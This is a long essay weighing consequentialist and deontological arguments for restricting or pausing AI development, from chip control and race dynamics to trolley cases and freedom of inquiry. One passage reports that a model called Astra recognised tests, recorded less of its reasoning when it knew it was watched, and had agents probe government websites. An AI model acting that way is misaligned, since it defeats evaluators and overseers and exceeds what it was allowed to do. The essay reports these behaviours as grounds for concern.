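Carlsmith thinks the case for ideal restraint is strong and that the hard questions begin when we stop assuming ideal conditions. Computing power is the easiest thing to control, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and only a handful of companies make them. Algorithms are much harder to control. He cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years if it had a tenth of the leader's computing power, and in about four and a half years if it had a hundredth.

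These time estimates are rough. Research would probably slow down if fewer people could work on it openly or run large experiments, but AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building something catastrophic. He is much less hopeful that it could stay confident for decades. Governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself" to be sure that no one anywhere was improving algorithms in secret.

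If the pause holds and an American company believes its next system is safe, somebody has to check. Within one country a regulator can do this, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Companies show the regulator their methods in confidence and keep competing. But an international body would need inspectors whom both the American and Chinese governments trusted with their most valuable secrets. If either government suspected the inspectors of passing those secrets to the other, it would expect every safety review to help the other's hidden projects.

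Governments could avoid the problem by sharing everything, but few security services would agree to that. They could approve nothing, but that brings back the danger of a pause that never ends. They could also merge their work into a single project, which is the option that worries Carlsmith most. Whoever ran the only project allowed to build superintelligence might gain enough power to rule everyone else permanently, and a pause imposed by one country's overwhelming military force could lead to the same result. Permanent rule of this kind would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if the treaty prevented extinction.

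He worries less about national regulators, since they already have the power to stop dangerous products. A recent American case is less reassuring. In June 2026 the US government banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, apparently through export controls. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the campaigner Liron Shapira welcomed the precedent, although he thought the officials had bad motives and a "boneheaded" rationale. On the same livestream, Prakash Narayanan called the ban "a little bit of a small tyranny". They could both be right. A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a model because it dislikes the company, and that is easier when the law doesn't say what counts as dangerous.

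Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, if one company or country won the race outright. So the table should compare the risk of concentrated power with a restriction to the risk without one. A pause might even reduce this risk by giving governments time to set up checks on AI companies and on themselves. Carlsmith leaves open whether the risk would rise or fall on balance.

### Whether rivals would keep racing

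A common objection to any pause is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If that were true, a treaty would collapse as soon as someone could cheat, and the most careful country would fall behind for nothing.

Carlsmith gives an example in which whether a country should rush depends on what its rival does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush as well, because you would be slightly safer and would prefer to win. If your rival is going slowly, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and hardly any prize is worth that. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does, so a country that rushes because it expects its rival to rush can cause the rival to do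 so.

A preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, works out the conditions more precisely. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Their choices depend on how far one is ahead of the other, and on four other quantities:

- W is the advantage of winning, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is how bad losing control of superintelligence would be, where a safe victory is worth 1.
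- σ is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build it.
- s is the chance that a state which races and wins stays in control. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, so racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps against a state that pauses. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

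C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally advanced states, q is one half and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C at least 1.6 | C at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C at least 0.8 | C at least 2.2 |
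| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C at least 0.8 | C at least 5.9 |

In the top row, two governments think losing control would be five times as bad as victory would be good. They can both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. If they think losing control would be only as bad as victory would be good, they both race. A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier.

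Under the top row's assumptions, however, a state with a lead large enough to give it a 95% chance of winning does best to pause whatever its rival does. Its pause gives the trailing state, which is cutting corners, a chance to catch up, so the trailing state still races unless C is at least 3.9.

In the model, a state that pauses can still go on to win, and if it does, its chance of losing control is zero. Roussel and colleagues thus assume that a pause makes superintelligence safe, and work out when a selfish government that believed this would want one. Their result counters the claim that no government ever would, but it doesn't show how much risk a real pause would remove, which matters a great deal for consequentialists. The model also gives both states the same C, but as Carlsmith points out, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what anyone else does.

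Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do believe in it. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 statement. The evidence supports their conclusion only weakly, because a president can fund a safety institute and still think that losing to China would be worse than a 15% chance of disaster.

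### Stopping alone

Without a treaty, a careful company or country might stop by itself. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) thinks this could make things worse. He prefers a global pause but wants a fallback in case nobody can arrange one. Under the fallback, careful companies stay ahead until the last moment, then pause together for as long as their lead allows, perhaps two months or six, and use their most advanced systems for alignment research. A careful company that stops today will have no lead when that pause is needed.

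Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander has picked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. A company could announce that it will resume training if its rivals don't follow, and meanwhile move its staff to alignment work and products. It would then lose some, but not all, of its lead. Irving doubts that a promise to pause only after others do would be any easier to get from a company, since it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors.

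The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues more bluntly that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, though he adds that he and Alexander differ less in practice than it may seem. For a consequentialist, the fallback could be such a reason, but only if the careful companies, whose record so far is mixed, would be safer than whoever replaced them and would stop when they needed to.

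In August 2026 OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, according to Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training again in late September, this time for its latest models, after its agents had probed US government websites. By Thanksgiving it had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

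OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading company can halt its most valuable project without collapsing and restart it afterwards, which a sceptic before August could have called impossible under commercial pressure. But both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided when each one started and ended. They provide very little evidence about whether it could hold back for two years while a rival overtook it, or whether inspectors could detect a company that only pretended to stop.

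They also don't show that a pause makes the product safe. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. That is a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone, provided someone can enforce it.

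### How a pause might end

Chips keep improving during a pause, and so do algorithms unless somebody stops the research. When the pause ends, developers could use all of that progress at once. If the computation needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, then after five years a training run would get about 180 times as much out of the same chips. This is an upper estimate, because a pause would probably slow the research too, but even a tenth of that gain would be a big jump for safety researchers who had spent the five years studying the old systems.

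Carlsmith's remedy is for developers to advance in steps, demonstrating safety again at each one, instead of pausing once and then lifting the restriction all at once. This only works while the rules bind everybody. If the treaty collapses because one side walks out, the progress that built up under the restriction arrives all at once, during a race.

Other people worry that development would never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November 2026, wolajacy argued that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. In wolajacy's account, AI advances because chips slowly get better and investors spend more and more money. Progress looks exponential largely because the spending is growing so fast. A pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement in chips,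 so it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest dry up.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) described the risk that AI development, once stopped, would never restart as low. She compared people who fear this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters say, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

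Grace seems to be right about investors. They can panic, but if chips keep getting cheaper, as wolajacy expects, the same experiment will cost less every year and somebody will eventually pay for it. The delay would then last decades, which matters a great deal to people alive now but very little in Bostrom's calculations. OpenAI's pauses of a few weeks were too short to test whether investors would wait for years. The more serious danger is that a government won't want development to restart. Falling chip prices won't help if the police close every laboratory, and officials who have run a global inspection system for thirty years may not want to end it.

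### Effects nobody can foresee

All these estimates concern effects that somebody has thought of, but people can't foresee most of what their acts bring about. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany. This seemed a good act at the time, but the woman was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her was a disaster when judged by its actual consequences. Almost any act can change who meets whom, and so who is born, with effects that spread until they far outweigh anything we could have predicted. Lenman concludes that we are clueless about which acts have the best consequences, and he counts this against consequentialism.

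A consequentialist can answer that she judges acts by their expected consequences. If you help an old man across the road, you might delay a driver by a few seconds and so change which child he conceives. That child might grow up to be a tyrant. But if you don't help, a different child might become a tyrant, and you have no reason to think either outcome more likely. The two possibilities cancel out, so the old man's safe crossing decides the matter. Hilary Greaves accepts this answer in *Cluelessness* (2016) for cases like this one, which she calls simple cluelessness.

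Greaves thinks we can't assume that an action's indirect effects cancel out when we have real reasons on both sides and can't say how they balance. She calls this complex cluelessness. For example, a charity that saves children from malaria will affect the size of the population, which will in turn affect wages, politics and the environment, in some ways for better and in others for worse.

A restriction on AI has both kinds of effect. A researcher who loses her job because of a cap on computing power may move to another city and have different children there, but we can ignore that. We can't assume that the effects of giving an international agency control over the world's chips cancel out, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm. The same is true of a delay that lets China catch up, of one that postpones better defences against engineered viruses, and of everything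 else in the table.

AI policy is in one respect easier to judge than most acts with distant effects, because extinction is permanent. The results of most policies are lost among later events, but if a restriction prevents extinction this century, we know at least that the far future could have people in it. A consequentialist still has to determine which policy makes extinction less likely, and that is the question on which the reasons on both sides are hardest to weigh.

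In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen asks what to do if the evidence doesn't support any single set of probabilities. Under one rule he considers, you must choose one option over another only if it does better on every reasonable set. Suppose reasonable estimates of a pause's effect range from lowering the risk by 2 percentage points to raising it by 0.3. The pause then does better on some estimates and worse on others, so under this rule a consequentialist may support or oppose it. A government that wanted a positive reason to forbid people from doing something would need one that doesn't depend on outcomes.

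Many consequentialists reject this rule. Mogensen himself shows that it may permit giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children rather than to one that prevents malaria. Someone who finds that absurd will probably also insist on a single best guess about the pause, however uncertain. She should then expect that guess to change often, and prefer policies that can be revised when it does.

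### Keeping the choice open

A reversible decision is worth more than an otherwise equal irreversible one if you expect to learn something, and economists call the difference option value. Suppose there is a one in five chance that superintelligence needs more safety research than it will get, in which case a pause would remove 5 points of risk. If the pause turns out to be unnecessary, it adds 0.1 points per year. These numbers are also invented, except the 0.1, which is Carlsmith's rate for dangers other than AI.

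A ten-year pause that nobody can shorten lowers the risk by an expected 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points. If governments can find out after three years whether they need the pause, and lift it if they don't, an unnecessary pause adds 0.3 points of risk instead of 1. The expected reduction then rises to 0.76 points, almost four times as much. A permanent ban could do far worse than either pause, because in four cases out of five it would give up superintelligence unnecessarily.

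Carlsmith emphasizes a third policy, which he calls "building the brakes". Governments would first gain the ability to stop AI development, then decide whether to use it. They could learn to verify where advanced chips are and how they are being used, and agree on inspections. If these preparations added 0.1 points of risk, and governments then stopped only when the evidence justified it, the expected reduction in risk would be 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.9 points. This is a larger reduction than an immediate pause would bring, because governments would avoid stopping unnecessarily.

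Building the brakes and waiting loses its advantage if the warning comes too late. If clear evidence arrived in time in only one dangerous case out of four, this approach would lower the risk by 0.15 points, and it would be better to stop at once and review the decision later. Astra can recognise tests, so the evidence may look reassuring until it is too late to act on it. Brakes also carry a risk even if nobody uses them, because the chip monitoring that makes a pause possible would be available to any later government, whatever it wanted to stop.

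Losing control of a superintelligence would be almost impossible to reverse. A pause leaves open the option of building it later, whereas building it may close off every other option, so a consequentialist who is unsure of the numbers has some reason to favour waiting. The strength of that reason depends on whether people could really lift the restriction. It would be easier to lift if the law set a review date at which the restriction lapsed unless legislators voted to renew it, although developers could then stockpile chips for that date. A cap on computing power would also be easier to reverse than a ban on algorithm research. A legislature could lift the cap quickly, and most researchers would still be working in the field, but after twenty years of a ban there might be hardly anyone left who knew how to do the research.

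## Why a good outcome may not be enough to justify an act

Suppose a government somehow settled all these estimates and knew that a restriction would make a catastrophe less likely without doing comparable harm. That would be enough to justify the restriction to a consequentialist, but a deontologist might still object. The arguments for her side come mostly from imaginary cases involving a few people, where we can stipulate the outcomes and see whether any disagreement remains.

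### The surgeon and the captives

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes a brilliant surgeon with five patients who will die today unless they get new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he politely refuses. Thomson reports that everyone she asked said the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

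If they are right, an act can be wrong even though it has the best outcome. A consequentialist may answer that somebody would find out, patients would avoid hospitals, and more people would die in the end. That is probably true of real hospitals, but the operation seems no better if nobody ever finds out. The worry about hospitals then begins to look like the wrong kind of reason. Killing the young man is surely wrong because of what it does to him, regardless of whether it keeps other patients away.

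The other famous case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians to discourage protests. The captain has picked the twenty at random. Since Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

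The surgeon's case is meant to show that counting outcomes can give the wrong answer, and Jim's that it can leave something out even when the answer is right. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right to tell Jim to shoot, but he objects that she finds the answer obvious. In her view, Jim has nothing left to think about once the lives have been counted, although most of us feel it matters a great deal that he would be killing a man. Jim's choice is also easier than the surgeon's in one respect, because the man he shoots would have died anyway.

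### Using people

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The word "simply" matters. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but the driver has agreed to drive and gets paid for it. The young man has agreed to nothing. Applied to him, the argument goes like this:

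1. A person has purposes of her own and can decide what to do with her body and her life.
2. Anyone who uses her for a purpose she has not agreed to treats her merely as a means.
3. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, however good the purpose.
4. The surgeon would use the young man's body to save the five, and the young man has refused.
5. So the surgeon would act wrongly.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) explains why a good outcome may not be enough to justify an act by comparing people with tools. People have claims that limit what others may do to them, while a hammer has none, even though there are better and worse ways to use or store it.

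It is hard to say what counts as using someone. Most attempts distinguish harming a person as a means from harming her as a side effect. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think she may. Now suppose she is standing on a footbridge over the line, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very fat man into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said she may not. One person dies and five live in both cases, but on the footbridge the fat man's body saves the five. The man on the side track is no part of the plan, since throwing the switch would save them just as well if he weren't there.

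The doctrine of double effect, an old Catholic teaching, builds on a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), it forbids us ever to intend an evil such as killing an innocent person, even as a means to something good. But if we merely foresee that our act will cause a death, good enough consequences might justify it.

Under one test Thomson considers, you use someone if your plan would no longer work if the victim vanished just before you acted. The surgeon's plan would fail, but the bystander's would still work. Thomson then describes a side track that loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would reach the five from the other direction if the one man's body didn't stop it. The bystander now needs the man to be there, so by this test she uses him just as the surgeon uses the young man. Yet Thomson can't believe that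 a bit of extra track makes such a moral difference.

The test also fails the other way round. In a case Thomson takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but lethal fumes would leak into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The plan would work without him, but Thomson still thinks it is plainly wrong.

A Kantian can accommodate the hospital case if she accepts that using people is only one way of wronging them. The loop case is harder. Some deontologists accept that the bystander must leave the switch alone. That position is consistent, but it means letting five people die because of the shape of the track.

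### Separate lives

A sensible person goes to the dentist because an unpleasant hour now will save her from a worse month later. John Rawls, in *Classical Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from his book *A Theory of Justice*, objects that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society. They imagine an impartial spectator who sympathises with everybody. Since he feels all our gains and losses as if they were his own, he will accept a loss to one of us for the sake of a larger gain to another, just as you accept the drill. Utilitarianism, Rawls concludes, does not take seriously "the distinction between persons". Nozick makes the same objection, and between them the argument is this:

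1. When I accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain of my own, the gain makes up for the loss.
2. When you impose a loss on me so that other people gain more, nothing makes up for it, because I don't receive what they gain.
3. There is no larger being, such as society, that suffers my loss and enjoys their gain.
4. So the size of the total gain can't by itself justify what you do to me.

Williams gives an example of how judging acts by total happiness can go wrong. A small racial minority harms nobody, but most citizens are so prejudiced that they hate the sight of its members. If the majority is large and unhappy enough, a utilitarian calculation could favour removing the minority from the country. Williams thinks a utilitarian could reasonably ignore unhappiness that comes from prejudice, but enough harmless pleasures could still outweigh one person's ruin.

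The 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's calculation are a total of this kind, added up across possible people who would each gain at most one life.

The argument is weaker than it looks. A contributor to the essay collection *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that nobody needs the "silly idea of a social entity" to compare gains and losses. It is enough to think it worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one, as nearly everyone does. If we refused to add up harms to different people, we would have no reason to turn the trolley away from the five and towards the one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would also have no reason not to turn it away from the one and towards the five.

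So the numbers must matter, and the argument can show at most that they don't always matter enough. Nozick makes the much stronger claim that no moral balancing can take place between people and that nobody may ever be sacrificed for others. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely", and that seems a fair description of this step. Because I am a separate person, I have a complaint when you make me worse off to benefit someone else, but it doesn't follow that my complaint outweighs every possible benefit.

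### Rights as limits

A consequentialist could include rights in her calculation by counting each violation as a bad outcome, perhaps a very bad one, and aiming for as few violations as possible. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it because he thinks rights limit what we may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations.

Take the judge who could stop a riot by convicting an innocent man. The rioters are about to violate a great many rights by killing people and burning their homes, whereas the judge would violate only one man's. If she wants as few violations as possible, she should convict him. But protecting people like him from judges who would trade them for something better is exactly what we wanted the right to do. Nozick therefore treats rights as "side constraints", which are limits on how anyone may pursue a goal:

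1. A person's rights are claims on everybody else not to do certain things to him.
2. These claims limit how others may pursue any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of rights.
3. The innocent man has a right that the judge not punish him for something he didn't do.
4. So she may not convict him, even to prevent worse violations by other people.

Thomson borrows a metaphor from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said that rights "trump" utilities, as even a low trump card beats an ace of another suit. But she doesn't think rights always prevail. In her view, the bystander who turns the trolley probably does infringe the workman's right to life. The workman never volunteered to die for the five, so the bystander wrongs him by turning the trolley, even though turning it is permissible.

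*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. You infringe a right if you cross the boundary it protects without permission or some other authorisation. You violate it if you also lack a conclusive justification. Lightly striking a man may infringe his right over his own body, but it need not violate that right if the blow is necessary and sufficient to save millions of lives.

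Some rights are also much weaker than others. Suppose the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing land that belongs to the man on the side track, or can work it only with his nailfile. Thomson is unsure whether the bystander may go ahead, but other people told her that the bystander clearly may, and she is prepared to agree because these are minor property rights. Anyone who shows that an act infringes a right must therefore also show how strong the right is. Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether a large enough catastrophe overrides even the strongest rights.

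### Doing and allowing

Side constraints make sense only if doing harm differs morally from allowing it. If failing to save someone violated his rights just as killing him does, the surgeon would violate one person's rights by operating and five people's by not operating. Either choice would violate someone's rights, so we would again have to choose the one that violated fewer people's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between killing and failing to prevent a death with two drownings. One person holds a baby's head under water until the baby dies. Another sees a baby lying face down in a puddle and could easily lift it out, but does nothing. Critics of the distinction say that someone who lets a person die when she could easily have saved him is as much to blame as a killer, and the puddle case seems to support them.

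But the puddle example understates the importance of the distinction, because the rescue takes no effort. Suppose instead that saving a stranger would take everything you own. Most people think you may refuse, though it would be admirable to give it up. Hardly anyone thinks you may kill a stranger, even if that were the only way to keep everything you own. The stranger's life and your property are at stake in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in whether you kill the stranger or decline to save them.

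Foot used the distinction between doing and allowing to explain the surgeon's case. She thought that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson replies that the bystander faces the same choice but is permitted to kill the one. The distinction can therefore be at most part of the explanation.

Thomson suggests that the bystander makes an existing danger threaten fewer people, by means that don't themselves infringe anyone's rights. The surgeon and the gas-makers create a new danger. The woman on the footbridge redirects an existing one, but she does it by toppling a man over a railing, which would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt. This account fits the cases well but doesn't fully explain them, since Thomson admits that she doesn't find it clear why redirecting a danger should have this special status.

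### Answering for what others do

Williams thought the distinction between action and inaction was important but too unclear to settle the hardest cases. He was more interested in whose act it is. Besides Jim, he describes George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more zeal. Scott Alexander gives a similar reason for wanting careful AI companies to stay in the lead.

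Judged by outcomes, George should take the job. Williams thinks that is the wrong answer, and traces it to something that every consequentialist has to accept:

1. For a consequentialist, what matters in the end is what happens, and it makes no difference who does it.
2. So I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent, including what other people do, as for what I do myself. (Williams calls this "negative responsibility".)
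3. Other people's plans, even wicked ones, can then require me to act against my deepest convictions, whenever that produces the better result.
4. It is absurd to demand that a person set aside the convictions on which he has built his life every time the sums come out that way.

He thinks such a demand attacks a person's integrity, by which he means the connection between what she does and what she most seriously believes. The demand also misdescribes who does what, because Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot anyone. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying.

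Williams argues that it begs the question to call Jim squeamish for putting his clean hands above nineteen lives. If Jim's horror were just an unpleasant feeling, it would count for very little against those lives. But it expresses his belief that killing the man would be wrong, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

This answers the retort, but integrity still seems the wrong basis for a constraint. Williams himself remarks that the Indians rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. A fanatic can also have plenty of integrity, and we don't want him to act on it. And the surgeon should leave the young man alone because the young man has a claim not to be killed, not merely to stay true to his own convictions.

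The argument better explains why there should be limits on what morality requires of us. It also applies better to a private person like George than to a government, since part of a government's job is to stop people from harming each other.

### Why not break a rule to protect it?

J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the other half of the book, thought that anyone who follows a moral rule when breaking it would do more good should explain why. He suspected such people of "rule worship" and thought deontologists had to answer a charge of heartlessness, since they apparently prefer obeying a rule to preventing avoidable misery.

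In the 1980s, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler sharpened this complaint. Suppose a gang will murder five innocent people tomorrow unless you murder one innocent person today. A deontologist says you must not. Scheffler grants that murders are especially terrible, worse than deaths from accident or disease, but asks how it can then be rational to forbid one murder when the result is five. Even if the deontologist cares about rights rather than happiness, he asks why she doesn't want fewer of the very acts she condemns. Nozick had raised the same puzzle about his own view, and philosophers now call it the paradox of deontology.

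A common answer is that each of us has our own duties. A parent has a special duty to look after her own child, and she doesn't fulfil it by abandoning him to help two other parents look after theirs. Similarly, my duty not to murder anyone doesn't require me to keep down the number of murders in the world.

This deals with the gang, but not with another of Thomson's cases. Suppose the surgeon's five patients are dying because he poisoned them himself, hoping to inherit their money. He now repents, and if he cuts up the young man to save them, he will have killed one person in his life instead of five. Thomson thinks he still must not do it. So his duty is to avoid committing this murder now, even though he will then have murdered five people, rather than to commit as few murders as possible. Thomson asks, "Why should the present tense matter so much?"

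Thomas Nagel looked for the answer in what it is like to do such a thing. In his example, your friends are badly hurt in a car crash on a lonely road. You find a house where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild. She has a car, but she panics and locks herself in the bathroom, and the only way to make her hand over the keys is to twist the child's arm. Seen from outside, a child's brief pain is less bad than your friends' deaths. But to carry out the plan you have to aim at the pain, twisting harder if the child isn't screaming loudly enough. Nagel thought pain is by its nature something to avoid, so a person who aims at it is acting against what makes it bad.

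Nagel's explanation captures something about deliberate cruelty, and it shows why the present act matters, since that is the one you are now aiming. Nagel thought the views from outside and inside the act were both legitimate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that how to combine them when they conflict remains mysterious. Your friends might also ask why your view should count for more than their lives. And the explanation covers only harm that we aim at, which leaves out the hospital that makes the gas, because nobody there wants the sixth patient to breathe it.

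Frances Kamm's argument starts from the victim's moral status. If morality permitted murdering one person to prevent five murders, any of us could permissibly be killed to prevent enough other murders. If morality forbids it, we all have a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability. The five murder victims have this status too, even though their murderers treat them as if they didn't, because they would lack it only if killing them were permissible. So when you refuse to kill the one, you are following a rule that applies equally to all six people, not sacrificing the inviolability of five to preserve that of one.

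Kamm's answer removes the apparent contradiction, because we could no longer get more of what the constraint protects by breaking it. Critics have replied that we might also want another status, a strong claim to be rescued. If others may kill one person to save five, each of us is less inviolable but has a stronger claim to rescue, and it isn't obvious why inviolability should matter more to someone whom a gang is about to murder. Besides, the fact that we would like to be inviolable is hardly evidence that we are.

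The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some rules both give us a reason to obey and exclude certain other reasons from consideration. A juror may have to ignore a confession that the police obtained illegally, however convincing it is. A constraint against killing might similarly exclude the good that a killing would do. This describes how a constraint works, but it doesn't explain why we should ignore the good of preventing five murders.

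Nobody has yet explained the paradox in a way that most deontologists accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a huge thorn in the deontologist's side". This is a serious weakness, but perhaps not a fatal one. People can know that an act is wrong before they can say why, and anyone who gives up constraints because of the paradox must accept that the judge should convict the innocent man.

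### Whether to trust these judgements

A bolder consequentialist will argue that our reactions to the surgeon and footbridge cases are unreliable. If so, they are not evidence against consequentialism, and we need to explain them only as facts about psychology.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued along these lines. Greene scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas, and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the dilemma involved something like pushing a man off a footbridge than when it involved throwing a switch. Singer's plausible explanation is that for most of human history people could kill each other only at close quarters, so we evolved a horror of hitting and shoving but not of operating machinery. He argues that whether you kill someone with your hands or with a switch makes no moral difference, so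 we shouldn't base a moral theory on feelings that depend on the method.

This casts real doubt on the footbridge case but does less to explain the others. Thomson permits throwing a railway switch but condemns manufacturing a gas, which is no more violent. She also thinks that making the fat man fall onto the track by wobbling the handrail he is leaning on would be just as wrong as pushing him, even though it doesn't require touching him.

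Consequentialists also need intuitions. Smart doesn't try to prove utilitarianism. He appeals to generalised benevolence, the wish that things go well for everyone, and hopes his readers share it. Evolution presumably helped shape our sympathy for other people too. Singer replies that evolution would favour sympathy for relatives and allies, not equal concern for strangers, so the impartial principle is more likely to come from reason. He may be right about its origin, but the belief that a judge must not frame an innocent stranger doesn't favour our relatives either.

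McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that consequentialists who want to reform morality radically think common sense is mistaken about constraints, while many other moral theorists treat our intuitions as key evidence that we can't ignore. The second group seems right, provided they don't give every intuition equal weight. A judgement that changes when a loop of track is added to the trolley problem deserves less confidence than one that stays the same across cases set in a hospital, a courtroom and a town square.

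### How far the arguments reach

If any of these arguments succeeds, some acts, such as killing the young man for his organs or convicting the innocent man, need more than a good outcome to justify them. But in most of the cases somebody kills or gravely harms a person who threatens nobody, and a law that forbids a company to train a powerful AI system doesn't do that. The law doesn't use the company's researchers either, at least by Thomson's test, because we would be just as safe from their system if they had never existed. It may still take away something they have a right to, such as the freedom to investigate whatever they like. That right could be as strong as the young man's right to his heart or as weak as the workman's right to his nailfile.

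## Whether restricting AI research wrongs anyone

A ban on AI research would forbid researchers to investigate some questions and perhaps to publish what they already know. People who own computers could no longer use them as they liked, and companies could no longer make some products that their customers want. Some patients might die of diseases that a more advanced AI would have cured. The ban would make all these people worse off without necessarily wronging them. When a town builds a bridge, the ferryman loses his living, but he had no right to keep his passengers. Constraints count against a restriction on AI only if the restriction infringes somebody's right and that right is more than an interest to weigh against everyone else's.

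### Freedom to ask and freedom to experiment

Scientists sometimes claim a right to investigate whatever they choose. Stich (1978) points out in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that an unlimited right would entitle a researcher to study the married life of professors by observing Stich's bedroom without asking him, or to give small children massive doses of plutonium to see what happened. He concludes that free inquiry is a right, but one that must sometimes yield to other people's rights. The philosopher Philip Kitcher observes that even people with an almost religious faith in free inquiry rule out some methods. They remember the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

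The usual compromise lets scientists ask any question but limits the methods they can use to answer it. *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (The Harvard Crimson, 1976) records a Harvard debate over genetic engineering in which one speaker said that scientists must be free to ask any question but not to endanger other people.

The philosopher Hans Jonas explained in the same year why this line has become harder to draw. He argued that inquiry gained its freedom when it was mostly contemplation, as when astronomers watched the planets without affecting them. But modern scientists learn by acting on the world, and the hope of learning something has never exempted people from the ordinary rules about what they may do to each other. Large-scale AI research is an extreme case, because developers find out what a bigger system can do by building one. A cap on training runs therefore limits an action,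 much as a laboratory safety rule does, and leaves everyone free to think about what a bigger system would be like.

In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer questioned the ends of research as well as the means. He thought there might be a few things we would be better off not knowing. For example, a cheaper way to separate isotopes would lower the price of electricity slightly but make atomic bombs far easier to build. He criticized scientists who leave it to society to prevent the misuse of their discoveries, since society usually adopts whatever makes a profit or seems to strengthen its defences. But he thought restraint could mean "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition", and in *The Presumptions of Science* (1978) he preferred to call such knowledge "inopportune" rather than forbidden.

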